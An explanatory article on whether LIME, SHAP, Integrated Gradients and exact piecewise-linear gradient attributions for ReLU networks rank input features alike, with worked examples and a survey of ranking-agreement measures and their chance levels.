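# Do LIME, SHAP and exact gradient-style attributions agree on which input features matter most?

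## What do LIME, SHAP and exact gradient attributions compute?

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. A doctor can use these scores to judge whether the prediction is based on sensible grounds.

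The three methods score input features in different ways. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) perturbs the input, queries the model and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature its Shapley value, a share of credit defined in cooperative game theory. Exact gradient attributions need no sampling. Many networks are linear in the neighbourhood of any given input, and the scores come directly from that linear formula. Whether the methods rank the same features highest depends first on what they compute, and they can disagree even on a function of two variables without any of them making an error.

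### Networks, logits and baselines

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training sets these numbers so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. The numbers then stay fixed, and attribution methods are applied to the trained function.

The Iris dataset, a standard teaching example, records four features for each of 150 flowers: the length and width of the sepals and of the petals. The task is to predict which of three species each flower belongs to. A network for this task passes the four numbers through one or more hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one raw score, called a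 logit, for each species. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An attribution explains one of these outputs, and papers differ on which. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the main methods into one notation, uses the logit instead.

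Most methods also need a baseline, a reference value that stands for a feature being absent, because a network cannot run with an input missing. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace this need to the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The baseline is usually a black image for image data, and often zero or the training-data average for tables. Given a baseline x′, many methods are designed to produce scores that add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the prediction for the input x and the prediction for the baseline.

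### LIME

LIME treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro and colleagues start by translating the input into components that a person can read, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which components are present. LIME then switches off a random selection of components, queries the model on the resulting input z, and repeats this many times. Each sample gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x:

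π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here σ, the kernel width, sets how far "local" reaches. Finally LIME looks for the linear function g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the samples and Ω penalises complicated explanations. In the text and image experiments Ω caps the number of components that may have a nonzero coefficient. A sparse regression (the Lasso) picks those components, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

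LIME handles tabular data differently, because a numerical feature such as blood pressure has no obvious "off" state. In the version analysed in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), it draws perturbations from a Gaussian distribution whose parameters can come from the training data. By default, LIME fits a ridge regression, which shrinks large coefficients, and divides each numerical feature into intervals. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that the resulting score belongs to a statement such as "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8" rather than to feature 3 itself.

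A LIME score can therefore be any of at least three different quantities: the effect of replacing a feature with a baseline, a slope fitted to nearby points, or the effect of a feature's value lying in a certain interval. LIME scores from two papers may not measure the same thing.

### SHAP

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, answers a question about fair division: if a group of players earns a joint payoff, how much of it is due to each? For attribution the players are the d features and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is

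φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

with the sum running over every set S that does not contain i. The factor in front looks forbidding but has a simple reading. Suppose the features arrive one at a time in random order. The factor is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the output at the moment when feature i arrives.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sums of the shares in each game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea to machine learning. They observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a constant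 plus one number for each feature that is present, and proved that only the Shapley values satisfy a similar set of requirements within this class.

The theorem does not specify v(S), and defining it requires deciding how to treat the absent features. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the features that are present. Because that expectation is hard to estimate, they simplify it. If the features are independent, one can average over background data. If the model is also linear, one can replace each absent feature with its mean. Sarpong and Commey call the simplest variant, with one fixed baseline, the single-reference value. They use the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) to show how much the attributions depend on the reference. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. With a baseline of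 (1, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so x₂ gets all the credit.

Computing Shapley values directly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, about a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimator for arbitrary models, turns the problem into a regression that looks much like LIME's. It fits a linear function to masks of ones and zeros, drops the complexity penalty and gives a mask with |z| features present the weight

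π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|))

where C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. With four features, a mask with one or three features present has weight 0.25 and a mask with two has 0.125. For the empty and the full mask the formula gives infinity, which means that the fit must match the model exactly at those two points. A regression over all masks returns the Shapley values exactly. In practice KernelSHAP samples a small share of the masks, so its results carry estimation error.

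SHAP differs from LIME mainly in how it weights samples. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the full input, while SHAP weights nearly empty and nearly full masks equally. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's heuristically chosen weights do not in general recover the Shapley values.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a network at an input measures, for each feature, how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the gradient alone can give no credit to a feature that changed the output. For example, take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at the input is zero.

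Integrated Gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values with the same single baseline do. Sundararajan and colleagues report that computing the scores takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

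### How a ReLU network becomes a linear formula

Exact attributions rely on ReLU being piecewise linear. For any given input, a ReLU unit is either on and passes its value through, or off and returns zero, and both operations are linear. Once the on/off pattern of all the units is fixed, every operation between the input and the logits is therefore linear.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write this out for two hidden layers. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices of the two hidden layers and the output layer, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ their biases. The first hidden layer computes W₁x + b₁ and applies ReLU. Let M₁ be a diagonal matrix, a mask, with a 1 for every unit that is on for this input and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

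h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = M₁(W₁x + b₁)

because multiplying by M₁ keeps the positive entries and deletes the rest. The second layer works the same way with its own mask:

h₂ = M₂(W₂h₁ + b₂)

The logits are W₃h₂ + b₃. Substituting h₁ into h₂, and h₂ into the output, gives f(x) = Ax + D with

A = W₃ M₂ W₂ M₁ W₁

D = W₃ M₂ W₂ M₁ b₁ + W₃ M₂ b₂ + b₃

Each entry of A corresponds to one feature and one class. It is the sum, over all paths from that feature to that class's logit through active units, of the product of the weights along each path. D is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the weights and masks that come after it. Adding layers only adds more factors to these products.

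The formula holds for every input with the same masks. These inputs form a linear region, a convex shape with flat sides, and the regions tile the whole input space. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) derives the formula for any number of layers and draws the regions of a toy network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. The six hidden units could form 64 on/off patterns, but the network has only 22 regions.

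Inside a region, a small step δ changes the logits by Aδ, so A is the gradient of the logits, with one row per class. (The gradient is undefined on the border between two regions, but borders have no volume and data points almost never fall on them.) Ordinary backpropagation in any deep-learning library therefore returns the same A as the exact formula. Multiplying each entry of A by the value of its feature gives the score known as gradient times input. For one logit, these scores add up to f(x) − D. Sundararajan and colleagues call gradient times input a reasonable starting point, since practitioners inspect linear models the same way, by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value.

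### Tools that extract the formula

Several groups have built tools around this formula. For the same network and input, the tools must all compute the same A and D, since only one such pair exists. They differ in which regions they cover and in which quantity they use as a feature's importance.

OpenBox, introduced in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), handles ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions. It reports the slopes without multiplying them by the input, along with the coefficients of the inequalities that enclose the region. These coefficients explain why an input falls under one formula and not a neighbouring one. The published algorithm goes through the training examples and computes a formula only when an example lands in a new region, although Barua and colleagues describe OpenBox as enumerating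 all regions. For a network with ten hidden units that told images of ankle boots from bags, Chu and colleagues found 78 of the 1,024 conceivable activation patterns.

Aletheia, the Python package of Sudjianto and colleagues, likewise uses only regions that contain training data. Its importance score for the whole model is an average of squared slopes across regions, weighted by the number of training examples in each. The package can also merge similar regions into a simpler model. Its diagnostics show how local these formulas can be. On a credit dataset of 9,871 samples, with four-fifths used for training, a network with four hidden layers of 40 units split the training data into 7,423 regions, and 98.2% of those regions contained either a single example or examples of a single class.

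For each input, Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), a tool by Barua and colleagues, runs the network once, records the masks, multiplies out A and D, and reports slope times value for each feature. It then converts these logit contributions into probability contributions using the derivative of the softmax. Because the softmax is nonlinear, this conversion is a first-order approximation, and the probability contributions need not add up to the probability, even though the logit contributions and D add up to the logit exactly. To rank features over a whole dataset, Re3 averages the contributions across inputs. Barua and colleagues compare Re3's output with LIME and SHAP.

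For very small networks, every region can be enumerated. Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, search all on/off patterns and use linear programming to discard the impossible ones, so that they can rewrite a deep network as an equivalent one with three hidden layers. The number of candidate patterns doubles with every added unit. Explaining a single prediction doesn't require this enumeration, because each input lies in one region.

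### A worked example

Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂

at the input x = (1.5, 1.2), with baseline (0, 0). It is a genuine ReLU network, since x₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) and two further hidden units can carry the second feature to the output. The prediction is 2 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.2, and the prediction at the baseline is 0.

**Gradient times input** uses the local formula, which is f = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 at this input because the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) is on. So A = (2, 1) and D = −2. The scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 for x₁ and 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 for x₂, which puts x₁ well ahead.

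**Shapley values.** The output is 0 with both features absent, f(1.5, 0) = 1.0 with only x₁ present, f(0, 1.2) = 1.2 with only x₂ present, and 2.2 with both. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 1.0, and adding it second raises it by 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0. Adding x₂ raises it by 1.2 in either order. The scores are therefore 1.0 for x₁ and 1.2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The line from the baseline crosses x₁ = 1 two-thirds of the way along, so the slope of 2 applies only to the last third, and x₁ scores 1.5 × 2 × 1/3 = 1.0.

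**LIME with Gaussian perturbations.** Suppose LIME draws points from a Gaussian cloud of width s around the input, with independent features, and fits an unpenalised linear model to the raw feature values. (Weighting by distance only narrows the cloud, so s here is the width after weighting.) The least-squares slope for each feature then equals the function's slope averaged over the cloud. The slope for x₁ is 2 where x₁ exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. The input is 0.5 above that threshold, so the share of the cloud beyond it is Φ(0.5/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The coefficient of x₁ is therefore 2Φ(0.5/s), which is about 2.0 at s = 0.1 and 1.38 at s = 1. The coefficient of x₂ is always 1. As s grows, the coefficient of x₁ falls towards 1 but stays above it, so LIME ranks x₁ above x₂ at every width.

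**LIME with switching to the baseline.** If LIME replaces features with zero, as it does with words and image patches, it fits its regression to the same four outputs as the Shapley calculation: 0, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.2. The function 1.0 z₁′ + 1.2 z₂′ fits all four exactly, so the sample weights make no difference. Without a penalty, the regression returns 1.0 for x₁ and 1.2 for x₂, which ranks x₂ first.

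| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.0 | 1.2 | x₁ |
| Shapley value, baseline zero | 1.0 | 1.2 | x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 1.0 | 1.2 | x₂ |
| LIME, Gaussian, s = 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | x₁ |
| LIME, Gaussian, s = 1 | 1.38 | 1.0 | x₁ |
| LIME, switching to zero | 1.0 | 1.2 | x₂ |

The methods in the table fall into two groups according to what they measure. Gradient times input and Gaussian LIME both start from the slope around the input. The other methods measure how the features contribute to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Approximation does not explain this split, because every number in the table comes from exact arithmetic or a limit of infinitely many samples. LIME appears in both groups, so the split is not between LIME and SHAP either.

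The bias term D accounts for the gap. The gradient-times-input scores add up to 4.2, but the prediction rose by only 2.2 from the baseline, and the difference is the −2 in the local formula. That −2 comes from the threshold inside the unit, since 2(x₁ − 1) = 2x₁ − 2, so raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the prediction. Gradient times input applies the slope of 2 to the whole of x₁ and leaves the −2 unassigned. The Shapley calculation sets x₁ to zero, which turns the unit off and removes both the slope and the threshold, so the score for x₁ includes both and is 3.0 − 2 = 1.0. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that the Shapley value reduces to slope times distance from the baseline as long as all the masked inputs stay in the same linear region. That condition fails here because setting x₁ to zero moves the input into a different region.

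In this example, the −2 can clearly be attributed to x₁, because only x₁ feeds the unit it comes from. In a trained network, most units take in many features, so their thresholds can't be attributed to any single feature.

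## How is agreement measured, and how much would chance produce?

With only two features, as in the worked example, two methods rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. With more features, the methods can partly agree, and whether that is enough depends on how people use the explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

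The interviewers also asked what counts as disagreement. Of the participants, 21 (84%) cited different top features, and they typically look at the first five to ten. A difference in sign was cited by 19 (76%), for example when a past bankruptcy counts towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in the other. Another 18 (72%) cited a different order among the top features, and 16 (64%) cited a different relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Hardly anyone compared the scores themselves, and 24 (96%) said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a total.

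### Measures for the top features

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, corresponds to the most common answer. If Aₖ and Bₖ are the sets of k features with the largest absolute scores under two methods, then

top-k overlap = |Aₖ ∩ Bₖ| / k

This ignores signs, the order within the top k and everything below it. Rank agreement takes order into account. Writing aⱼ and bⱼ for the features that the two methods put in position j,

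rank agreement = (number of positions j ≤ k with aⱼ = bⱼ) / k

Rank agreement makes no distinction between a near miss and a complete miss. If one method puts an extra feature in first place and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every feature moves down by one and rank agreement is 0, although the top-5 overlap is still 0.8. Signed rank agreement is stricter again:

signed rank agreement = (number of positions j ≤ k with aⱼ = bⱼ and equal signs) / k

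None of the three takes the size of the scores into account once the ranking is fixed.

Whether two methods appear to agree can depend on k, the number of top-ranked features compared. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares two estimators of the same Shapley values on database columns. The estimators often agree perfectly on the top few columns but frequently diverge as k grows.

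### Measures for the complete ranking

Spearman correlation uses the positions of all d features. If feature i has rank rᵢ under one method and sᵢ under the other, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1))

The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping the last two features lowers the value as much as swapping the first two, so the measure doesn't depend on where in the list a disagreement occurs.

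Kendall correlation counts pairs of features instead. With P pairs in the same order under both methods and Q pairs in opposite order,

τ = (P − Q) / (d(d − 1)/2)

*Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, notes that when there are no ties, τ is twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1. A τ of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of the pairs are in the same order. Like Spearman correlation, τ gives the top and bottom of the list equal weight. A variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for tied features.

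Both correlations can be low when two explanations look much the same to a reader. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives the example of a sentence from a film-review dataset. Heat maps from several attribution methods highlight roughly the same words, yet the average τ between the methods is 0.01. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) blames the conversion to ranks, because tiny differences between nearly equal scores can reshuffle the order. It recommends Pearson correlation, which works on the scores u and v themselves:

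r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²)

Here ū and v̄ are the mean scores. Pearson correlation does not depend on the units or zero point of each method's scores, so it avoids part of the data scientists' objection to comparing raw scores. But one large score can dominate the result. For example, suppose four features score 10, 1, 2, 3 under one method and 10, 3, 2, 1 under the other. The methods agree on the first feature and rank the other three in opposite orders. Pearson correlation is 0.92, while Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation applied to the ranks, is 0.2.

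### Measures that give the top more weight

A mistake about the most important feature usually matters more than one about the least important. For this reason Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, use a weighted version of Kendall correlation and rank-biased overlap (RBO). RBO averages the top-j overlap over all depths j, with weights that shrink as j grows. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) adds that RBO can compare lists that contain different items, which Kendall correlation cannot. For two complete rankings of the same d features, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use

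RBO = (1 − p) Σ pʲ⁻¹ oⱼ + pᵈ

where oⱼ is the top-j overlap, the sum runs from j = 1 to d, and p = 1 − 1/d sets how quickly the weights shrink. Signs and score sizes play no role.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from the evaluation of search engines. One method serves as the reference and gives every feature a relevance, and the other method supplies the order:

DCG = Σ relⱼ / log₂(j + 1)

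NDCG = DCG of the other method's order / DCG of the reference order

Here relⱼ is the relevance of the feature in position j. NDCG ignores signs, and exchanging the two methods can change its value.

NDCG also has a high minimum. With four features of relevance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the reference order has a DCG of 7.32 and the reversed order has 5.48, so the worst possible ranking still scores 0.75. The minimum depends on the relevance values and how they enter the sum. Replacing rel with the common alternative 2^rel − 1 lowers it to 0.60. If only one of the four features has any relevance, ranking it last scores 0.43.

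The following table shows the measures for four features, with linear relevances for NDCG. The last column is the average over all 24 possible orders.

| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Fully reversed | Random order, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement, k = 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
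| RBO, p = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| NDCG | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Shuffling the features produces an NDCG of 0.87 on average, so a score that high is not evidence of strong agreement. RBO can also overstate agreement. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) compared LIME with a ranking derived from logical proofs about the model. On a lending dataset with nine features, the average RBO was 0.59, which suggests moderate agreement. But the average Kendall correlation for the same rankings was −0.36, so on balance the two methods put more pairs of features in opposite order than in the same order.

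### What chance produces

Suppose one method ranks four features and the other orders them at random. There are 24 possible orders, so the two rankings match exactly 1 time in 24. Three other orders differ from the first ranking by one swap of neighbours, which lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.8. Chance therefore produces a correlation of 0.8 or more 4 times in 24, or one in six. A two-sided significance test counts a complete reversal as equally extreme, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, and no single pair of four-feature rankings can pass the usual 5% threshold.

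If the d features are shuffled at random, Spearman and Pearson correlation both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d − 1). Each position holds the same feature in both lists with probability 1/d, so the expected rank agreement is 1/d for every k. If signs are also random, with each equally likely, the expected signed rank agreement is 1/(2d). Each feature in one method's top k has probability k/d of being in the other's, so the expected top-k overlap is k/d. Replacing oⱼ in the RBO formula with its expected value, j/d, gives an expected RBO of 1 − (1 − 1/d)ᵈ, which never falls below 0.63.

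The next table uses the feature counts of four datasets common in this literature: Iris, COMPAS (criminal defendants), German Credit, and Spambase (e-mails). The NDCG row assumes relevance scores that decrease linearly from d to 1.

| Under random shuffling | 4 features | 7 features | 20 features | 57 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Spearman | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Expected top-5 overlap | – | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
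| Expected rank agreement | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Expected RBO, p = 1 − 1/d | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expected NDCG | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Top-5 overlap provides very little information about agreement when there are only seven features, because two sets of five out of seven must share at least three members, so the value cannot fall below 0.6. Krishna and colleagues use this setting, k = 5 of 7, for COMPAS, alongside stricter measures.

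To put such numbers on a common scale, one can divide the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance and subtract the result from 1. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between human raters, has this form, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses it to test whether quality metrics rank attribution methods consistently. For a top-5 overlap of 0.8, the corrected score is 1 − 0.2/0.286 = 0.30 with seven features and 0.78 with 57.

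Averaging over many predictions narrows the range that chance can produce. With four features, the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation under chance is 0.58 for one comparison and 0.06 for the mean of 100 independent comparisons, so a mean of 0.2 would be well beyond chance if the comparisons were independent. But the inputs all go through the same model, and if each method ranks the features in nearly the same order for every input, 100 comparisons provide little more information than one.

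Two methods can also agree more than chance would predict without ranking the important features alike. Suppose they agree on which 5 of 20 features matter but order the features at random within the important and unimportant groups. Their Spearman correlation averages 0.56, about two and a half standard deviations above zero, and their top-5 overlap is 1. Their rank agreement over the top five is only 0.2, so a reader would learn almost nothing about which feature came first. Hwang and colleagues therefore use a more demanding comparison, a Mallows model that generates two perturbed copies of one shared ranking. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability of a ranking by a factor q between 0.3 and 0.5. The model gives the expected disagreement between two noisy versions of the same ranking. They chose the range of q to match the variability they had observed, so the model provides a reference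 scale, not a formal test. Repeated runs of a single method can also differ, which limits how closely two methods can match.

Features with a score of zero can inflate agreement. A sparse LIME explanation leaves many features tied at zero, and software has to put them in some order. If the code orders ties by column number for both methods, the tied features appear in the same order even though their scores don't support it. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) handles the related problem of irrelevant words in text by leaving out any word that no method places in its top k. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* gives all N − k columns outside the top k the same average rank, (N + k + 1)/2.

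### Local and global rankings

All the measures apply both to a local ranking, which explains one prediction, and to a global ranking, which comes from scores averaged over many predictions. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose methods A and B produce these absolute scores for three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, first input | 2 | 3 | 1 |
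| A, second input | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, second input | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Average for A | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average for B | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The global rankings are identical, but on each input the methods disagree about every position, and their Spearman correlation is −0.5. Averaging across inputs cancels differences that change direction from one input to another, but not one method's consistent preference for a certain feature.

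*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) compares LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit. Their absolute scores, averaged over 200 inputs, correlated well, especially on the two datasets with only eight features. But when the researchers compared each feature's rank input by input, most features showed significant differences. On the income data, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP ranked occupation and race higher. Averaging cannot fully explain why the scores agreed better than the ranks, because it does not cancel consistent differences. The two comparisons also used different measures. The first used Pearson correlation on scores, where a few large values count most, and the second used ranks.

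Global rankings can also disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) explained a credit-default model with 17 input features. SHAP's and LIME's global top tens shared eight features. Two random top tens would share 5.9 on average, and eight or more about one time in 19. Among the eight shared features, 20 of the 28 pairs were in the same order, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. These results are modest evidence that the two methods agree on which features belong in the top ten and weak evidence that they agree on the order.

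A global ranking also depends on whether the average uses signed or absolute scores. According to *φ-Table* (2025), a paper on statistical summaries of SHAP, global SHAP rankings commonly use absolute values, which discards the direction of each effect. Signed averages keep the direction but let opposite effects cancel. In Pratama and Tseng's model, applicant income ranked third by average absolute SHAP value, but its scores had the same sign on only 53% of the explained applications, so a signed average could have ranked it much lower.

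Positive and negative scores can cancel completely when averaged. For the linear model f = 5x₁ + x₂, gradient times input gives scores of 5x₁ and x₂. If both features have been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as is usual before training a network, both signed averages are exactly zero over the training data. On a test set, the signed ranking depends on small chance differences between the sample means. Absolute averages recover the larger influence of x₁, but noise biases them upward. A feature with no effect and a noisy estimate gets a positive average, about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise if the noise is Gaussian. If a comparison used signed averages for one method and absolute averages for the other, the global rankings could differ even when both methods gave identical scores for every input.

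## When must the methods agree, and what makes them differ?

Any two methods can be expected to show some agreement by chance. How much more they can agree depends on the model, and for some functions their scores must be mathematically identical.

### Linear models

Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, an input x and a baseline x′. Adding feature i to a set of present features moves its value from xᵢ′ to xᵢ and changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), whichever other features are present. The Shapley value is the average of these identical changes. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from x′ to x, and the slope is wᵢ everywhere. Gradient times (input minus baseline) uses the slope at x alone, which is also wᵢ. All three methods therefore give

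φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)

If SHAP averages over background data, the feature's mean replaces xᵢ′. LIME with Gaussian perturbations fits a linear function to a model that is itself linear, so it recovers the weights wᵢ exactly at every kernel width, provided the sample is large enough to determine them.

Slopes and contributions can rank features differently. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at x = (0.5, 4) with baseline zero, the slopes are 3 and 1, but the contributions are 1.5 and 4. Slopes also depend on units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its slope by 1,000 and leaves its contribution unchanged.

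Standardising the features removes the problem of units, but slopes and contributions can still rank the features differently. Suppose a linear model gives weights of 2 and 1 to two independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slopes always rank the first feature higher. The contributions, measured from the mean, rank the second higher whenever |x₂| > 2|x₁|, which happens for 30% of inputs. Averaged over many inputs, the absolute contributions are also in the ratio 2 to 1, so the two global rankings agree.

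Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, observed this split in a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. On 100 test points, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, returned the model's weights. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME returned the weights multiplied by the feature values. LIME agreed with KernelSHAP because the paper's version of LIME switches features to zero.

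LIME's text and image versions behave the same way. On a linear text model, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that a word's score is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its feature value. The factor is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking. For images, when the replacement value is zero, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that a patch's score is the sum of each pixel's coefficient times its value. A patch of zero-valued pixels therefore scores zero, however large its coefficients are.

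### What LIME computes on tables

The intervals that default LIME uses for tables are p bins per feature, normally four with equal shares of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The regression then sees only whether each feature landed in the same bin as the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* derives the coefficients that this procedure approaches as the number of samples grows. For a linear model the limit is

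βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · wⱼ · (mⱼ − m̄ⱼ)

where mⱼ is the mean of the values drawn from the input's bin and m̄ⱼ is the average of the means of all p bins. SHAP with background data gives wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). With four bins, LIME's score is thus roughly 4/3 of the SHAP value that the input would have after rounding each feature to the mean of its bin. The 4/3 applies to every feature, so only the rounding can alter the ranking.

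That rounding can be severe. If a feature is uniform between −10 and 10, its four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. Values of 0.5 and 4.5 both round to 2.5, although their SHAP values differ by a factor of nine. With five bins, the middle bin has mean 0, so any feature whose value falls there scores zero regardless of its weight. In a demonstration with ten features, moving from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

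*Explaining the Explainer* analyses a variant of LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the input. Each coefficient is then the model's partial derivative times a factor that differs between features. LIME can therefore rank features differently from the partial derivatives. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, one choice of input and settings gives coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 makes the second coefficient zero. In the default version, the kernel width has no effect on LIME's coefficients for a linear model.

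### Additive models and interactions

An additive model has the form f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Each feature can have a curved effect, but no feature changes the effect of another. The Shapley value of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ′), because the other terms cancel. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of fⱼ between xⱼ′ and xⱼ and arrives at the same difference. Gradient times (input minus baseline) instead extends the tangent at the input back to the baseline. For a smooth fⱼ, Taylor's theorem gives the gap:

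fⱼ′(xⱼ)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) − [fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ′)] = ½ fⱼ″(c)(xⱼ − xⱼ′)²

for some c between xⱼ′ and xⱼ. The gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance to the baseline.

Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) as an example of saturation. The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Adding a second feature through the term 0.2x₂, with x₂ = 1, makes Shapley values and gradient times input rank the two features in opposite orders. The Shapley values are 0.993 and 0.2, while gradient times input gives 0.034 and 0.2. In a ReLU network, the kinks between linear regions have the same effect as curvature, as they did in the two-feature example with the threshold at 1.

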